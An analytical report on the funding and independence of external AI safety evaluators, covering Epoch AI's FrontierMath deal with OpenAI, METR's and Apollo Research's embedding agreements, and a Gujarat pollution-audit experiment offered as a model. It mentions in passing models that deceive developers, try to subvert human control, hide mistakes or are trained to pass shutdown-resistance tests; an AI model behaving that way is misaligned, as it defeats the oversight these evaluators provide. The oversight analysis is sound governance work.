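Funders could influence findings by choosing which organisations to support, but detecting this would require studying organisations that closed or never started, and those leave few records. Even the available records are hard to interpret, as the funding history of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests AI safety methods, shows. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that Redwood's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for a little over two more years at the same rate. The fall in revenue may be partly an effect of accounting, because US charities often record a grant that covers several years as income in the first year. The figures also do not show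 whether any donor was unhappy with Redwood's findings. Redwood was still active in 2026, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside METR.

An organisation with two years of funding left must soon persuade someone to renew it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for such work "unpredictable and insufficient".

AI companies also select evaluators by deciding who gets access. Reuters reports that experts have raised concerns about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing who reviews them. An evaluator that no company gives access to will struggle to build the record it needs to attract donors, so the companies' choices may influence which evaluators survive even if the companies fund none of them.

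### Who pays for AI evaluations?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the broadest attempt to trace this money. It covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, and maps all 519 evaluations cited in them to the organisation that ran each one and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by others, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to test.

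*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. With so few evaluators, one donor's decision can noticeably change which risks anyone tests for.

The conference study also finds that funding is concentrated among a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, significantly more than "chance allocation alone would produce". But donors look for people they trust in a field with few candidates, so we'd expect more concentration than chance would produce even if no donor had ever influenced a result. A comparison with another young and specialised science would better show whether funding for AI evaluation is unusually concentrated.

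The map also depends on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose. If they disclose as poorly as the editors of social media research did, a great deal of money could be missing from it. System cards are selective too, because developers write them. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote some evaluations over others by deciding who gets access and what to feature in a system card. If a developer left an embarrassing outside test out of its card, that test would not appear on the map.

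### What does general support protect when one donor provides it?

Coefficient Giving supplied $47,845,707 (96%) of the $50,056,707 in gifts of at least $70,000 for which Epoch AI states an amount. Only $3.41 million of Coefficient Giving's money is labelled for a particular purpose: $2.74 million for the data-centre tracker, $600,000 for computing and $70,000 for improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark. These sums exclude all paid work and a gift from Schmidt Sciences with no stated amount.

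About 93% of Coefficient Giving's money to Epoch AI was general support, which protects Epoch AI's choices only until a grant runs out. Coefficient Giving made a large grant every April from 2023 to 2025, which suggests that Epoch AI usually had to think about renewal within a year or so. All the other donors with stated amounts have given a total of $2.2 million since March 2023, less than a tenth of Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant, so they are unlikely to replace Coefficient Giving's money if it stops.

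There is no public evidence that Coefficient Giving has used this power to influence Epoch AI's work. One donor that attaches few conditions may also leave an organisation freer than five donors that each pay for a project they have chosen, but only as long as the single donor continues not to interfere.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, lists five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and argues that diversified funding will help it keep its independence. Without knowing how much each gave, we can't tell whether one of the five dominates. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, backs one of them, the AI Safety Fund. Three others, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support Epoch AI. An organisation can therefore diversify its own funding without bringing new donors into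 the field.

Epoch AI's rules for choosing partners apply to paid work, not to donations. Besides editorial independence, it considers whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether the project will improve understanding of AI, whether the results will be public, and whether Epoch AI can learn from the partner. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. This is a sensible protection, because an evaluator that undercharges AI companies subsidises them with its donors' money. Favouring partners who make important decisions about AI is harder to reconcile with independence, because it leads Epoch AI towards the companies whose models it measures. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

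None of these rules limits how much of Epoch AI's income may come from one donor. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, so that it will have more money in scenarios where its work matters most. This gives it a financial interest in the growth of the industry it studies. It discloses this interest, and because its portfolio is diversified, it has little reason to favour any one company.

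### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, Kevin Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, claimed that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success. His post on X, which drew nearly five million views, was a response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just named METR as a suitable outside evaluator. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) also mentions David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, among METR's critics.

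Bass argues that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic, and Bass says that his shares went to the Good Ventures Foundation, where their value grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Bass says that the foundation is the main funder of a network of organisations around Anthropic, including those that fund METR. He argues that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, so METR cannot harm Anthropic without endangering its own funding.

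The shares are real, but some details are doubtful. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify Bass's claims, reports Moskovitz's statement that his Anthropic shares "are entirely in our foundation". *Forbes* estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports assets of $10.1 billion and does not name Anthropic. If $7.7 billion is added to those assets, the stake makes up about 43% of the total, assuming that it is at the top of the *Forbes* range and that Good Ventures holds it.

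The weakest part of the argument is the connection to METR. METR's named donors do not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures on much of its giving. The donors it does name include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. But METR says it has many other supporters, and it lists pooled funds, which may carry money from donors it does not name. It also has an earlier link to Coefficient Giving, which in 2022 recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

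Critics also point to personal ties. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. According to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a forum post from before the dispute, Dario Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that the researcher Joe Benton had just joined METR from Anthropic. Such a recruit brings knowledge of how the company works, which an evaluator badly needs, but may also have friends there and perhaps own shares in it. Owning shares would be a more direct conflict of interest than anything in a donor's portfolio.

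METR says that its funders have no say in its projects and that it takes no money from AI companies or their employees. Its rule on employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, METR was open to gifts from companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It also admitted that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". In its current conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and to disclosing, in its reports on companies, any that remain. As Protos notes, the policy also says that METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

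Accepting payment can also be a respectable policy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they would in larger and older industries. Without such income, an evaluator depends on donors, who can have interests of their own. If a harsh report by METR lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a stake of $7.7 billion would lose $77 million, which is more than the $71 million in commitments that METR had announced in August. A donor with such a stake would have an obvious interest in METR's verdicts, even if it never mentioned them.

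Bass has therefore identified an interest that METR should disclose if any of its money comes from that source. He has not shown that METR receives such money, or that any donor changed a finding. His theory is also difficult to test. He says that alarm about AI benefits Anthropic and its network, but also that METR cannot risk damaging the company, so both alarming and reassuring reports would fit the theory. A testable version would predict that METR exaggerates what Anthropic's models can do and is too kind about the company's safety practices, compared with how it treats OpenAI, Google and Meta. METR has assessed all four, but four companies are too few to separate favouritism from real differences between them.

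METR has shown that it does not take the most obviously compromising kind of money, but it names its donors without saying how much each gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether its funding is broad. They cannot calculate its largest donor's share, as they can for Epoch AI. METR would answer its critics better by publishing these amounts, and any large holdings its main donors have in AI companies, than by giving another assurance that funders stay out of its projects.

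The best evidence about METR would come from its reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. An organisation that had to avoid embarrassing Anthropic would have had good reason to play this down, so the disclosure counts somewhat against Bass. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking whether METR interpreted that evidence too generously.

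## How much control may an AI company keep over evaluators it pays or admits?

An AI company can influence an evaluator by paying for its work or, even without paying, by letting it examine systems that outsiders otherwise could not. OpenAI has done both, and its 2024 contract with Epoch AI shows how a competent evaluator can lose trust by accepting terms it should have refused.

### FrontierMath

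Epoch AI published the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and Epoch AI kept the problems private so developers could not train models on the answers. The accompanying paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI revised the paper to thank OpenAI for its support only after that announcement.

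In January 2025 a commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had stopped Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He apologised and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, could see the questions and most of the solutions, and had promised verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI.

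Epoch AI could use these held-back problems to check the promise. If OpenAI had trained a model on the solutions it could see, the model should do better on those 250 problems than on the other 50. But Epoch AI could detect only large effects this way. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the standard error of its score is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50), or 6.1 percentage points, on the 50 problems and 2.7 points on the 250. The standard error of the difference is √(6.1² + 2.7²), about 6.7 points, so a gap of up to 13 points could be luck. OpenAI could also see the questions in the held-back set, so it could hire mathematicians to answer them. When Epoch AI added a harder tier in 2025, it held back 20 of the 50 problems, a much larger share.

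There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. In Epoch AI's test in April 2025, the released version of o3 scored about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. However, OpenAI had used more computing power, and both the model and the problem set had changed since December.

OpenAI's ownership of the problems mattered because Epoch AI presented FrontierMath to the public as a way to compare rival companies. It would have been unremarkable for a private test meant for OpenAI's own engineers. The secrecy clause did the most harm, because for six weeks readers didn't know that one competitor had seen the questions and had no reason to treat its score with more caution. The mathematicians couldn't make an informed choice either, because they didn't know which company would own their problems.

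Epoch AI addresses the first problem by promising to keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer companies equal access. For the second, it now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. Its public client list shows two further engagements with OpenAI in 2026, one to audit FrontierMath's data and one to build a verifier for a related set of unsolved problems. Epoch AI gives amounts for almost all its large donations but not for this work, so readers can't tell how much it depends on OpenAI's money.

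*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Epoch AI and many other organisations, proposes that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on an evaluator's questions or the model's answers without the evaluator's explicit consent. OpenAI's promise to Epoch AI covered only training, and nobody outside the two organisations could have held OpenAI to it. The paper also suggests that evaluators consider planting recognisable "canary" data in their tests, to detect later whether a model had been trained on them.

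### Independence by permission

Epoch AI ran into trouble because of limits on what it could disclose. But even an evaluator that is free to publish anything can be at a disadvantage if the company controls what it sees, as Meta's studies of the 2020 US election showed.

Meta worked with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. It paid for the data collection but did not pay the academics, and it gave them the final say over their papers, subject to checks for privacy and legal problems. To protect users' privacy, Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project independently. When the first papers appeared in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but thought the project a poor model for later collaborations. He called it "independence by permission". Meta had decided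 that the project would happen, and its staff knew far better than the academics what data there was to ask for.

One of the papers compared Facebook's normal feed with a chronological one. In 2024 researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed the normal feed during the experiment to reduce misinformation after the election. The comparison may therefore not apply to the feed that users ordinarily saw. Meta did not alter the academics' conclusions, but it controlled the system they were studying.

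An evaluator inside an AI company is in much the same position. It may be free to write what it likes about the training runs, logs and employees it knows about, but still depend on the company to tell it about any others.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted six METR employees. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal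 the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms, which belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights, plus employee-like access. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

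Anthropic has a veto over what evaluators in the lowest tier publish, but it needs one less there than it would with METR, because an evaluator on a narrow investigation sees fewer secrets. A careless report on biology might help somebody make a weapon, but a right to remove hazardous details would prevent that. Anthropic may want to see how a new partner handles sensitive material, and it says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. That creates another problem, because the company whose work SecureBio is judging also decides whether SecureBio gets them.

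OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Each is narrower in scope than METR's work at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months examining four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, ITPro reports. METR will mainly look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. METR will set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

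| Evaluator and company | Question | Access | Publication | Does the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI for OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI ordered a mathematics benchmark, which Epoch AI designed | OpenAI saw the questions and most solutions | Epoch AI published, but at first could not name OpenAI | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No approval needed. Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | No cash, but free model use |
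| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | Only with Anthropic's approval | Unclear |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) at Anthropic | Model tests, including attacks on the model | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's | Yes |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed claims about subversion | Material relevant to those claims, and approved employees | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information | Unclear |
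| METR at OpenAI | One training run that OpenAI selected | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | After redaction of confidential information | No cash, but free model use |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Set by the scope of the assessment | After redaction of confidential information | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public | Unclear |

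OpenAI says that these assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, in which six companies agreed to outside assessment. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that is plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention a stronger commitment. On 12 September, Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised that evaluators would have employee-like access. The promise to engage an outside assessor is much easier to keep, because a company could fulfil it with a single narrow study.

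### Who pays, and with what?

METR takes no cash from AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Giving METR free use of a model to test that model is like letting an inspector into a factory without charging for entry, but free tokens for METR's own engineering save it money it would otherwise have to spend. METR could end that dependence by buying its engineering tokens with money from donations.

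An evaluator's accounts can therefore understate how much it depends on a company. If it receives $10 million in donations from others and $2 million worth of free tokens from one developer, that developer provides a sixth of its support but may not appear in its list of donors. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of annual fees. It suggests that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. Any limit will miss much of the dependence unless it counts free model use as well as fees.

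The planned UK biosecurity laboratory will face the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million in credits and access, which is more than the AI Security Institute gained in the 2026 Budget. The offer may cost the companies much less than that. If running a model costs 30% of the price customers pay, credits with a list price of £200 million cost £60 million to provide. But if the companies withdrew, the laboratory would need £200 million to buy the same amount of use, so the list price is the better measure of its dependence. The credits also can't pay a biologist's salary. If the laboratory is going to judge whether these companies' models help people make pathogens, the companies should first commit the credits for a fixed period.

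Apollo Research differs from METR because it favours fair pay for evaluators and in January 2026 became a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose. It keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company, and says it won't accept work that would misrepresent its results. It is unclear whether OpenAI is paying for the pilot, or whether companies are paying Transluce or SecureBio for their current assessments. To judge a report, readers need to know whether the evaluator was paid and, more importantly, whether payment depended on the findings. Evaluators could easily publish both facts.

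Goodfire sells technology for examining the inside of AI models, and Mowshowitz thinks its project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that may later sell itself to OpenAI or a rival has a financial interest that a nonprofit does not. That interest would matter most if OpenAI publicly cited Goodfire's findings as proof that its models were safe.

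### What may a company withhold?

Companies have stronger reasons for withholding some kinds of information than others. Customer data belongs to people who never agreed to an evaluation, and even the evaluators who want the most access accept that companies should withhold it. Companies also have a strong reason to withhold legally privileged advice, because if they show it to outsiders, they may lose the right to keep it out of court. OpenAI currently faces this risk, since California sued it in November over its safety practices.

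Trade secrets are a harder case. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks, and rivals would certainly like to know how a leading model works. But some designs make a model's reasoning harder for people to read, and an evaluator needs to know about them to judge whether anyone could catch the model deceiving its developer. Under the terms NDTV describes, METR cannot see Anthropic's model architecture, so it can tell readers about this limit but not whether the architecture contains a problem.

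Refusing an evaluator access to evidence does more damage than asking it for a redaction, because an evaluator that has seen the evidence can still take it into account and object if the company is hiding a fault. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo will find that promise hard to check without knowing what the withheld material contains.

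According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment requires the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, said that if a model does well in a test of whether it resists being switched off, only somebody with such access can find out whether the developer trained it to pass.

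Apollo's terms on redactions are better. It will publish two reports that include its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. A reader might then learn that Apollo found a serious problem without seeing the evidence for it. This is far more useful than not learning of the problem at all, but the reader has to trust Apollo's judgement.

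An evaluator can make that trust easier to give by saying whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, METR has done this after reading an unredacted version of a company's safety document. However, it has not always done so. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* marks conclusions that depend on such evidence but does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

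The same review is also encouraging evidence that a company can tolerate public criticism from an evaluator and continue to work with it. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey the company had relied on. METR published this while it depended on Anthropic for access, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. We can't tell from one case how often evaluators soften their findings to keep a company's goodwill.

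### Who may employees talk to?

Evaluators learn a great deal from talking to a developer's staff. An engineer can tell them that a log is incomplete, or that colleagues were worried about a result that never reached the safety team. METR proposed on 14 October that developers should allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI has accepted much less. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

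Apollo also may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it on their word alone. If an engineer mentions that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo can report this only if it finds independent proof, perhaps in the training records, or if OpenAI provides an attestation, which is a formal statement confirming the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but without independent proof it may not publish what the engineer said.

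This rule has some merit. Employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and an evaluator should not publish a casual remark as established fact. A formal statement is also more useful to readers than an anonymous quotation, because they can hold the company to it. But OpenAI controls both ways of confirming the remark, since it decides whether to make the statement and which records Apollo can search for independent proof. An evaluator with wider access to the records would need attestations much less.

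Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. It also said that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

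OpenAI is right that the field is new, and it would be reasonable to start with a small group of employees while both sides learn how to protect secrets. But the approval rule does little to protect trade secrets, since an approved employee may know as many secrets as anyone else. It mainly lets OpenAI know who is talking, so an engineer who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored must either stay silent or reveal the conversation to the company.

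Staff may be especially cautious about talking to evaluators because OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI's statement to NPR defended the new programme, but NPR's story includes no explanation from the company for the dismissals. Korbak's role doesn't prove that he was dismissed for his contact with evaluators, but employees who don't know the reason may still decide that it is safer not to talk to them. OpenAI could reduce that fear with a written promise not to punish staff who speak to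 evaluators within agreed confidentiality rules.

### Do the agreements meet the evaluators' own conditions?

On 18 September, two months before OpenAI's announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published the terms evaluators wanted in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). METR, Transluce, SecureBio and others had founded the forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Staff of METR and SecureBio and the head of Transluce signed in a personal capacity.

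The letter's first condition is that evaluators have full editorial control. They should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings. METR meets this condition at Anthropic. SecureBio lacks full editorial control because it needs approval to publish. Faculty does not meet the condition because its parent company, Accenture, is a large customer of Anthropic. A harsh report could damage a business relationship worth much more to Accenture than the evaluation.

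The second condition is that companies admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Both companies have started to do this, and OpenAI's choice of four organisations is a strength of its programme. But those four mostly study separate questions, so they will have few opportunities to disagree. Having a second evaluator repeat one of the assessments would be a better check on it.

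Transparency is the third. The forum would let evaluators publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a redaction process with a time limit. Without the time limit, an argument about a few sentences could delay a report until the model it concerns is obsolete. The terms that NDTV, CNA and UA.News report for METR at Anthropic include narrow categories of redaction but no deadline. The forum also wants evaluators to have direct access to the company's board, so that people with authority over the managers could see evidence that the public could not.

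The forum's standard is that evaluators should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic gives METR nearly that much, though it also withholds legally privileged information and model architecture. OpenAI falls well short of the standard. Apollo Research called for employee-equivalent access in late September, and it describes its November agreement with OpenAI as a first step. Apollo had little bargaining power, because if it had refused, OpenAI could have continued without it and outsiders would have learned less.

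The forum's AEF-1 standard turns similar principles into terms that evaluators can adopt for particular studies, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the standard rules out payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose any financial dependence and lets them choose their own methods instead of only checking the company's. An evaluator can commit to the first two terms on its own, but it needs the company's cooperation to choose its methods and to get enough time. The standard is also the source of the 20-day guideline that SecureBio's test of Astra fell far short of.

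Companies can fairly object to being judged against these documents, because the evaluators who wrote them have an interest in more access and secure funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly addresses this concern. It would let companies correct factual errors in a draft, supply missing evidence and have their objections printed in the final report, with arbitration for remaining disputes. It would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they assess and impose a waiting period on staff who move between the auditor and the company, in either direction. The waiting period would address companies' fear of losing secrets to rivals only if it also covered evaluators who leave for a competitor. Companies could reasonably ask for that in return for giving up a veto.

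Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR has more freedom than a bank inspector in that it can publish, while inspectors' reports are normally confidential. But a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors. Anthropic chose METR, and the published accounts of the agreement do not explain what would happen to METR's access if Anthropic disliked a report.

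Here both companies' arrangements are furthest from the forum's remaining condition, protection against retaliation. Donations protect METR's salaries from an angry developer, but they cannot replace lost access. As *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, an evaluator whose payment does not depend on its findings may still believe that its future access depends on them. A notice period would make retaliation slower and more visible. If Anthropic had to give METR six months' notice, and METR could finish its current assessment and tell the public it was leaving, Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but not in time to stop an unwelcome report.

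## Which ways of paying evaluators keep funders at a distance?

A notice period would slow down an AI company that wanted to punish its evaluator, but the company would still have chosen that evaluator and might be paying it. Somebody else could choose and pay the evaluator instead. The best evidence on what this changes comes from the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

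Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause serious pollution have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, samples the waste water and boiler gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Factories used to hire and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

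Audit firms with a reputation for leniency found it easier to win new clients, even though the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and no firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row.

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator took the 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit and chose about half of them at random for a new system, which ran for two years. The rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

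1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
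4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories that had kept the old system. There, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. A companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, shows that under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

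In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These 15 firms reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't their customer, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old system. That is a fall of 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which makes sense because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for those far over the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top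 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons for thinking that those readings were real.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because the researchers introduced the first three together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can keep the extra money and still invent readings, and checks do less good if factories can still hire the most lenient auditors. More scrutiny alone may not achieve much. In a separate part of the project, retired officials roughly doubled the number of government inspections, from two a year to four, and a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

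In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state. Software now picks the auditor, so officials have no discretion, and factories pay a fixed price. An organisation can therefore pay for its own evaluation, as long as it controls neither who receives the money nor how much they get. The gains may not have lasted, however. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people repeating the readings might start to collude with the auditors.

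### What carries over to AI?

The fixed fee carries over most easily. A fund could set a fee and a number of days sufficient for a serious test, so that evaluators would not compete by promising to be quick. SecureBio's four days with Astra suggest that fixing the time is as important as fixing the fee.

Random assignment is harder in AI safety because there are few evaluators and they have different specialties. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all trained to take the same measurements. If a fund randomly assigned biologists to find out whether a model deceives its developer, the evaluation would be bad even though the choice was fair. The fund could still choose at random between the two or three teams able to do a particular job. Where only one team is qualified, at least the fund would choose it instead of the developer. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments of more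 than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and an embedded evaluator similarly needs time to learn how a developer works.

A fund would need to repeat some part of nearly every AI assessment, because each evaluator completes so few. A Gujarat audit team could take on 15 factories and visit each three times a year. If each of those 45 visits had an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, the team would have about a one in 23,000 chance (0.8⁴⁵) of avoiding every check. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that completes three large assessments a year would have a 51% chance (0.8³).

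The fund would also need to know the right answer. Two laboratories can measure the same chimney, but nobody has an instrument that shows whether a model would deceive its users. If a second team disagrees with the first, it may just have used another method. The fund could get around this by planting faults, for example by training a model to hide a particular behaviour, mixing it in with ordinary assignments and seeing which evaluators found it. Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for AI evaluators, if possible without telling staff which cases are tests. Such tests reward accuracy without rewarding either alarm or reassurance, but they only measure skill at finding the kinds of fault that somebody knows how to plant.

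The comparison is weakest on access. A Gujarat factory that submitted no audit risked closure, although about 30% of factories in each group submitted none and many of those went unpunished. An AI company can usually refuse an evaluator without breaking any law, and it may show less to an evaluator it did not pick. A pool that pays salaries but cannot obtain access may produce evaluators who are independent but know very little. The pool could reduce this problem by asking developers to sign one published access agreement that covers any evaluator it sends. It could also collect and distribute free model credits as it does cash, so that no evaluator's credits depended on the company it was testing.

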